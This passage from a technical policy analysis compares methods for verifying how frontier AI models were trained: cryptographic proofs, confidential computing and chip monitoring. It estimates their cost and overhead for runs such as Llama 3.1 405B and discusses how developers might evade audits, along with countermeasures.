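Their "full-step proof" covers much less than a full training step. They calculate its cost for 2,048 tokens, whereas a step in Meta's run processes about 16 million. The larger batch doesn't change the cost of checking most of the sampled values, because each depends on only a few thousand multiplications regardless of batch size. But each entry in a weight's gradient is a sum over every token in the batch, so checking the same number of gradient entries with 16 million tokens would raise the cost of the proof about 240-fold, to more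 than $3 million.

The trainer could commit to partial gradients for small parts of the batch, and the auditor could check only some of them. This would require much more hashing, because each partial gradient is as large as the model. The 0.5% to 1.5% estimate does not include this extra hashing.

The claimed saving from sampling also looks too high. At 90 constraints per multiplication, checking every multiplication for 2,048 tokens would take about 2 × 10¹⁷ constraints, or 8,600 times the sampled amount. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues give 5.5 × 10¹⁸ constraints and an 82,000-fold saving, which are also inconsistent with each other. The error does not affect their estimate for the sampled proofs, which they calculate separately.

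### How easily an altered step escapes

If a trainer alters a fraction *f* of the entries in a matrix and the auditor checks *k* random entries, the alteration escapes with probability:

(1 − *f*)ᵏ

For *f* = 1% and *k* = 4,605, this is 0.99⁴⁶⁰⁵ ≈ 8 × 10⁻²¹, so the claimed detection probability of 1 − 10⁻²⁰ is slightly conservative. With the same sample, a change to 0.1% of the entries goes undetected 1% of the time, and a change to 0.01% goes undetected 63% of the time.

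These probabilities apply only to a matrix that the auditor checks. The auditor must first pick the right step, and for this the numbers are much worse. The next table gives the chance of picking at least one altered step in a run of a million steps, assuming that every check of an altered step succeeds:

| Steps altered | 10 steps checked | 1,000 checked | 10,000 checked | 100,000 checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
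| 1 | 0.001% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 9.6% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

With ten full-step proofs, a single altered step goes undetected 99.999% of the time. The 10,000 cheap proofs improve the odds less than they appear to in the table, because each checks only one operation and a step has more than 2,600 matrix products. Detecting a single altered step with 99% probability would require full-step proofs for 990,000 steps and cost about $14 billion.

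A developer could alter a single training step to replace all of a model's weights with those of another model, trained elsewhere on undisclosed data. If every other step were computed correctly, only a check of that one weight update would find a mismatch. Slightly changing an ordinary step might gain the developer nothing, because one such step has little influence on the model.

The suggested mixture of proofs does not guard against such a swap, but a small extra check might. Common optimizers change each weight only slightly in one step, so the auditor could open a few thousand random weights before and after every step and confirm that none has changed sharply. Two openings for each of 4,605 weights need about 1.4 × 10⁷ constraints, so checking a million steps would take about half as much work as one full-step proof. A trainer could still swap the weights gradually, but that would take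 many altered steps, which random sampling catches much more easily.

Claims about total computation are easier to check. If the trainer runs undeclared steps, the network taps record the extra exchanges. If the model is larger than declared, its weights are at different positions in the Merkle tree, and the first opening is likely to reveal the mismatch. If the trainer uses α times as much data as it committed to, *Q* random checks of the training inputs detect this with probability 1 − α^(−*Q*). For twice the data, seven checks give a 99% chance of detection. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that such an audit would cost $15,000 to $25,000.

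This reasoning applies only to computation on the monitored cluster. The protocol fixes the starting weights, but its description of the opening proof doesn't include a test that they are random. A developer could therefore do part of the training on other machines and submit the resulting weights as if they were newly initialized. The auditor could prevent this by requiring starting weights generated from a public random seed.

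### The parts that nobody has built

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list thirteen open problems and expect a deployable proof of concept within about 36 months. Several of these problems affect whether the protocol could cover a current frontier model at all:

- **Mixture-of-experts models.** The model decides during training which experts process each token. The trainer would have to commit to these decisions as well, and the proof would have to check them.
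- **Reinforcement learning.** The model generates its own training text, so the proof must also show that the committed model produced that text and that the trainer scored it correctly.
- **Tensor parallelism.** The fast, repeatable all-reduce exists only as a design, and the taps cannot see traffic between GPUs in the same server.
- **The network tap.** It must hash at least 400 gigabits per second. Nobody has defined a stable way to match the bytes on the cable with the values in the trainer's Merkle trees.

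The base protocol covers only dense pretraining. A programmable network card could serve as a weaker substitute for the tap, but NVIDIA's BlueField-3 hashes about 10 gigabytes per second, a fifth of what a 400-gigabit link can carry.

The paper suggests using confidential mode to provide the missing evidence about traffic inside a server, which could work in principle. On Blackwell, however, confidential mode does not allow NVSwitch to add up the data, which is how the protocol makes exchanges repeatable with almost no overhead.

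Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider proving backpropagation, the calculation of gradients, the greatest risk. In one passage they write that nobody has demonstrated such a proof for a million parameters or more. Taken literally, this is wrong, because Kaizen and zkDL both did so for networks of about ten million parameters. Their paper describes zkDL as handling tens of millions and does not cite Kaizen.

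The detailed description of the problem makes a narrower claim, that no one has proved backpropagation for a full language model in native floating point. This is probably the intended claim, and it appears to be true, since Kaizen, zkDL and VeriLoRA all use fixed-point numbers. The target is a transformer (the type of network behind current language models) with at least a million parameters and gradients that exactly match the GPU's.

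The earlier systems show that the backward pass is not an obstacle in itself, and a sampled gradient entry involves the same kind of calculation as a sampled forward-pass entry. Matching the GPU's exact order of additions and rounding in every operation is more likely to be the remaining difficulty.

### Rerunning the sampled steps

A trainer can also commit to intermediate values and have them checked without zero-knowledge proofs. Xia and colleagues describe a working system that records values at the boundaries between blocks of layers during fine-tuning, then recomputes randomly chosen blocks in a TEE. Its training overhead was 11% to 36%, higher than the 2% to 10% estimated for the sampled-step protocol. For a 14-billion-parameter model, it stored 179 to 304 gigabytes per 2,048 training samples. This storage may account for part of the higher overhead. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues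 avoid it by keeping only hashes and recent weights.

*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also combines network taps with random sampling from committed records. It tentatively recommends evaluating the evidence in an environment with no outside connection, with zero-knowledge proofs as a fallback in case they mature enough to become the better option.

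For the same money, an auditor could check many more steps by rerunning them than by using proofs. If Llama 3 405B cost $100 million and took 950,000 steps, each step cost about $105, and rerunning one on similar hardware would cost about the same. A full-step proof costs about 130 times as much and checks only samples from a small part of the batch. For the price of the ten full-step proofs in the suggested mixture, an auditor could rerun more than 1,300 complete steps. But the developer's weights and data would have to enter the sealed environment, so both sides would have to trust it.

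## What each method would cost on a frontier training run

Confidential mode would have added about 9 to 18 days to the 67-day pretraining of Llama 3.1 405B, if the overhead on one server carried over to Meta's cluster of 16,384 GPUs. Proving every training step on that cluster would have taken about 180 years if proving took 1,000 times as long as training, the factor seen in LoRA proofs. At the factor of 500,000 that appears in policy research, it would have taken about 90,000 years. With current provers, proofs are practical only for much smaller jobs, such as a single fine-tuning stage.

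### The published cases side by side

For confidential mode, the factors in this table compare step times with and without protection. The papers on proofs use very different baselines, so their factors here compare the proving rate with 400 trillion operations per second, the speed each GPU in Meta's cluster sustained. Small networks could not keep such a GPU busy, so their factors estimate the slowdown for a large model at the same proving rate, not the slowdown in the original experiment.

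| Source or system | Model | Weights trained | Steps | Devices | Slowdown factor | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Seven models, up to 1.5B | all | timed per step | 4 Hopper GPUs | about 8 on average, 41.6 at worst | measured with substitute encryption |
| Verma and Drean | Gemma 4 31B | all | usually 80–100 | 8 H200s | 1.22 | measured |
| Verma and Drean | Gemma 4 31B | LoRA | usually 80–100 | 8 H200s | 1.48 | measured |
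| Verma and Drean | Llama 3.3 70B | all | usually 80–100 | 8 B300s | 1.27 | measured |
| Verma and Drean | Llama 3.3 70B | LoRA | usually 80–100 | 8 B300s | 1.42 | measured |
| Asad and Grunseid | 41B dense, 16-bit | all | timed per step | 8 B200s | 1.13 | measured |
| Asad and Grunseid | 41B dense, 8-bit | all | timed per step | 8 B200s | 1.24 | measured |
| Asad and Grunseid | 43B mixture-of-experts | all | timed per step | 8 B200s | 1.11 | measured |
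| Kaizen | VGG-11, 10M | all | 1, on 16 images | CPU | 25 million | calculated from measured time |
| *zkDL* | Fully connected, 10.5M | all | 1,024 | 1 A100 | 85,000 | calculated from measured time |
| ZkAudit | MobileNet v2 | some or all | 1, on 1 image | CPU | 10 to 31 million | calculated from measured time |
| VeriLoRA | Llama 2 13B | LoRA | 1, on 2,048 tokens | 1 A100 | 1,200, or 50,000 if the time covers one layer | calculated from measured time |
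| *zkLLMPoT* | 13B | none, scores finished weights | 0 | 1 A100 | not applicable | estimated from operator timings |
| Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues | Llama 3.1 405B | all | a sample of the run | whole cluster | 1.02 to 1.10, plus the proofs | estimated, not built |

No factor can be calculated for the confidential post-training of Kimi K2-Thinking, the 12-million-parameter recurrent network, or the LoRA prover in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, so these three cases are missing. The only figure for a model as large as 405 billion parameters is an estimate.

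### Llama 3.1 405B, worked through

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, citing Meta's own paper, put the run at about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations on 16,384 H100s. The time without any protection is then:

3.8 × 10²⁵ / (16,384 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 5.8 million seconds ≈ 67 days

They also collect cost estimates of $60 million to $120 million for runs of this kind. At $100 million, and with cost proportional to time, the published factors give:

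| Method | Slowdown factor | Time on the same cluster | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 1 | 67 days | none |
| Confidential mode, 41B dense model | 1.13 | 76 days | $13 million |
| Confidential mode, Llama 3.3 70B | 1.27 | 85 days | $27 million |
| Proof, rough factor for LoRA | 1,000 | 180 years | $100 billion |
| Proof, factor in policy research | 500,000 | 90,000 years | $50 trillion |

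A developer could keep the original schedule by adding GPUs, about 2,100 for a slowdown factor of 1.13 and 4,400 for 1.27. This would cost roughly the same as running longer if the larger cluster worked as efficiently.

Both confidential-mode factors were measured on single servers with eight Blackwell GPUs, whereas Meta used Hopper GPUs. Nobody has published a measurement for a cluster. The only Hopper measurement in which all weights were trained gives a factor of 1.22, or 15 extra days. These figures exclude the detour that data takes between confidential servers, which could add another 17 days at the earlier estimate of 25%.

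### Whether the factor of 1,000 carries over to full training

The factor of 1,000 comes from training only adapters while the model's original weights stay frozen. Full training would require a new commitment to all 405 billion weights at every step.

This matters little at Meta's batch size. VeriLoRA's prover needed 23 to 43 seconds per billion parameters to commit to its two largest models. At that rate, one A100 would need 2.6 to 4.8 hours for Llama 3.1 405B, and 16,384 of them would need about one second. A training step on the cluster takes 6 seconds, so an overhead factor of 1,000 allows 6,000 seconds to prove it. The commitments would take a tiny part of that time, even if they also had to cover the optimizer's running averages, because they are made once per step for some 16 million tokens. For the same reason, zkDL's factor of 85,000 would probably fall with larger batches.

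The factor could be smaller for a larger model, because sumcheck's work grows more slowly than the arithmetic it covers, and most of the remaining work depends on the number of intermediate values. In VeriLoRA, going from 7 to 13 billion parameters increased the arithmetic by 86% but the proving time by only 29%. Llama 3.1 405B has 31 times as many parameters as Llama 2 13B but produces only about 10 times as many intermediate values per token, since it has 126 layers with a hidden size of 16,384, compared with 40 layers and 5,120. If proving time grew in proportion to the number of intermediate values, the factor would fall from 1,000 to about 320, and the proof would take around 60 years.

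Meta's longer sequences could cancel much of this gain, because at 8,192 tokens they produce four times as many attention scores per token as the proof's 2,048-token sequences.

The larger uncertainty is still whether VeriLoRA's published times cover the whole model. If they cover only one layer, the 13-billion-parameter result implies an overhead factor of about 50,000, and the cluster would need 9,200 years to produce the proof.

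### How far the largest proofs are from a frontier run

Full-weight proofs have covered models of up to about 10 million parameters, roughly 40,000 times fewer than the Llama run's 405 billion. The full gap in scale is larger, because the Llama run also took about a million steps with very large batches.

Total arithmetic combines all three. zkDL's longest published proof covers 1,024 steps, or about 4 × 10¹² operations, which Meta's cluster performs in 0.6 microseconds. The largest VeriLoRA proof, for one step on a 13-billion-parameter model, covers at most 10¹⁴ operations, which the cluster performs in 16 microseconds. One Llama step processes as many tokens as 8,000 such proofs would cover. A proof of the whole step would also have to show that the developer correctly summed the gradients from all that text.

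Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates that training Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, 13 times as many as Llama 3.1 405B. Meta's cluster would need about 2.4 years for a run of that size. Confidential mode would add 115 days if it slowed training by a factor of 1.13, and 240 days at a factor of 1.27. A proof at a factor of 1,000 would take 2,400 years.

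In practice, a developer would use a larger cluster. With 13 times as many GPUs of the same speed, the run would still take 67 days, and confidential mode would add the same 9 to 18 days. If each operation cost the same, the added cost would rise from $13–27 million to $170–360 million.

The two training factors may not apply to reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its own training text. Overhead in this stage would depend heavily, as it does in serving, on whether the developer uses software patched for confidential mode. If the stage takes up much of the run, the overall overhead could be lower or much higher than the two factors suggest.

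### Where the factor of 500,000 comes from

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call an overhead of about 500,000 times the "prevailing estimate" for zero-knowledge proofs of training. They attribute it to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND on how states could check each other's compliance with AI rules, but don't explain how it was derived.

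Under some assumptions, results available when the working paper appeared give overheads near 500,000 times. Kaizen's 15 minutes per step is about 600,000 times what a GPU sustaining 10¹³ operations per second would need. zkDL's rate for a single step is about 600,000 times slower than an H100 in Meta's cluster. But the same two systems can give anything from 6,000 to 25 million, depending on the baseline and on how many steps the prover groups together. The 500,000 figure was therefore a reasonable order of magnitude for proofs of full training at the time, but these results do not show how it was calculated.

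VeriLoRA's 2026 results suggest a lower factor, between 1,200 and 50,000 against the same H100. For the arithmetic in a LoRA step, that is a 10-fold to 400-fold improvement on the older figure of 500,000. No 2026 result shows a comparable improvement for full training, so no measurement has replaced the older figure there.

The protocol that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose does not change it either. The 500,000 figure is for proving all the arithmetic, whereas their protocol later proves a small sample. They estimate that it would add 2% to 10% overhead on the training cluster, which they describe as roughly five orders of magnitude lower.

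Baker and colleagues propose a verification scheme that does not depend on such proofs. Its six layers use security features in AI chips, taps on network cables, sensors for measurements such as power use, whistleblowers, staff interviews and intelligence agencies. To keep the developer's models and data secret during the checks, they suggest confidential computing or a cluster that both sides have secured.

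*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes monitoring the chips used in large training runs. Shavit wrote that cryptographic methods "suffer large efficiency penalties" and could not yet scale to cutting-edge training. The paper came out in March 2023, four months before *zkDL*, so the methods it cited were joint training by several parties and proofs of inference for convolutional networks. Proofs have since covered individual fine-tuning steps on language models, but Shavit's conclusion still holds for a complete pretraining run.

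### The speed-up that proofs would need

Suppose a developer is willing to spend a tenth of the training budget on proving every step. The speed-up it needs is ten times the current slowdown factor:

| Starting point | Cost of proving, as a multiple of training | Speed-up needed |
|---|---|---|
| Attestable's claim for inference, if it held for training | 120 | 1,200 |
| VeriLoRA, if its times cover the whole model | 1,200 | 12,000 |
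| VeriLoRA, if its times cover one layer | 50,000 | 500,000 |
| zkDL, in large groups of steps | 85,000 | 850,000 |
| Factor in policy research | 500,000 | 5 million |

The top row is based on a vendor's unreviewed result and omits the backward pass. Known techniques fall well short of what the next row requires. The proof hardware that Xia and colleagues reviewed was at most 46 times faster than a GPU. Even with that full speedup, proving with VeriLoRA would take 26 times as long as training.

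Faster AI chips could increase the ratio of proving time to training time, because most provers do not use the chips' matrix units. If a new GPU trains four times as fast but proves only twice as fast, that ratio doubles even though the proof takes half as long.

Splitting the work among many machines would shorten the wait, but proving the Llama run within a year would take about 3.7 million A100s at VeriLoRA's higher rate, or about 150 million at the lower one. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that NVIDIA shipped nearly 4 million data-centre GPUs in 2023.

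If the proof were generated after the run, the prover would not have to keep up with training, and storage would not be the main obstacle. Storing the 770,000 terabytes of weights from every step would cost about $35 million at $90 per 2-terabyte drive, the 2024 price that Baker and colleagues use for another storage estimate. The developer would still have to plan for the proof before training and use the prover's number format from the start. A late proof is also less useful. One that arrives years after a model's release can't satisfy a rule requiring the developer to establish facts about the model before releasing it.

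### Proving a smaller job

A developer could instead prove the complete training of a smaller model. With GPUs at $2 per hour, $10 million pays for 5 million GPU-hours. At VeriLoRA's two possible rates, this would prove between 1.4 × 10²⁰ and 5.9 × 10²¹ operations. Under the common rule of thumb of 20 training tokens per parameter, the number of training operations is about 120 times the square of the parameter count, so the budget would cover a model of roughly 1 to 7 billion parameters.

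This assumes that the LoRA rates hold for full training, which nobody has shown at that size. A proof for a small model also does not show how the same developer trained its largest one. It would be most useful when the small model matters in its own right, for example because it is used to select documents for a larger model's training data.

Proving one fine-tuning stage of a large model looks more practical. LoRA fine-tuning of a 405-billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens takes about 1.6 × 10¹⁹ operations. At the same rental price, the proof would cost about $27,000 at the higher proving speed and $1.1 million at the lower one. Both are small compared with the cost of a $100 million pretraining run. The base model would be 31 times the size of the largest model with an existing LoRA proof, so memory could be a problem, although the prover handles one layer at a time.

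Such a proof could support a claim that a safety-related fine-tuning stage took place. Showing where the base weights came from would require separate evidence, such as an attested log from confidential mode.

Rerunning the training still takes much less compute than proving it cryptographically, if the auditor is allowed to see the weights and data. Srivastava and colleagues report training and auditing times of 6 seconds with their method on Kaizen's VGG-11 task.

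### The case for accepting confidential mode's overhead

Confidential mode is the only one of these methods that has been used to train all the weights of models with tens of billions of parameters. It would add nine to 18 days to a frontier run, a significant delay but one a developer can plan for. A cryptographic proof of the same run is infeasible at any price.

It also provides more direct evidence than outside monitoring. Baker and colleagues point out that a verifier relying on taps, sensors and interviews has to infer what the chips did, whereas on-chip security features can report the chips' code and data directly.

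Besides attestation, the overhead covers encryption, which makes it harder for an intruder or a data-centre operator to steal the weights. Shavit expected demand for such security features to grow as training became more expensive and theft a larger risk. A developer that already wants this protection would need to add little more than logging software and an audit to get signed reports, so only part of the 13% to 27% overhead would be due to verification.

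The electricity bill should also rise by less than the running time. Asad and Grunseid found that GPUs drew less power during training in confidential mode because they spent more time waiting for data. The overhead may also shrink as NVIDIA and training software developers remove avoidable delays.

### The case that 10% to 30% is too much

On a $100 million run, an overhead of 10% to 30% costs $10 million to $30 million. A competitor that doesn't use confidential mode can train a larger model for the same money or release the same model weeks earlier. Shavit argues that developers would accept a 1% overhead on training much more easily than 20%, and that very strict verification may make states less likely to comply. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues similarly set the limit at a single-digit percentage.

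The evidence may also be too weak to justify the price. According to Baker and colleagues, Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing and related security technologies. They also note that a developer's chips may come from suppliers the verifier doesn't trust, and that manufacturers usually cannot fix hardware flaws after production. At their assumed price of $30,000 per H100, replacing Meta's 16,384 GPUs would cost about $490 million, several times the cost of the run.

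The scheme that Baker and colleagues describe requires secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved system software. Confidential computing is useful in this scheme but optional. Secure boot alone does not encrypt every copy between CPU and GPU, so it should avoid most of the overhead measured in confidential mode. The verifier would then need another way to make sure that nobody changed data between the chips, such as cameras or sealed servers.

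In Shavit's design, firmware on each chip would save a copy of the weights in its memory at random times and record a hash. Inspectors would later check whether the declared training run leads to those weights by rerunning parts of it on a cluster that both sides trust. Shavit warns that the copying could slow training considerably if all the other chips have to wait for it.

In Meta's layout, each GPU held about 6.5 gigabytes of 16-bit weights, which take 0.13 seconds to copy at 50 gigabytes per second. If each of the 16,384 GPUs saved one copy per day at a different time, and the whole cluster paused for each copy, the pauses would total 35 minutes, or 2.5% of the day. With weekly copies, the overhead would be about 0.35%. Rerunning parts of the training would add to this overhead, and Shavit's design is high-level and has open problems, so these percentages are less certain than those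 for confidential mode.

For a developer that only wants to convince outsiders, the case against today's confidential mode seems stronger than the case for it. The overhead is high by the standards of verification proposals, and outsiders would still have to trust the hardware and the building. A developer that also needs to protect its weights has a much better reason to accept the extra 9 to 18 days.
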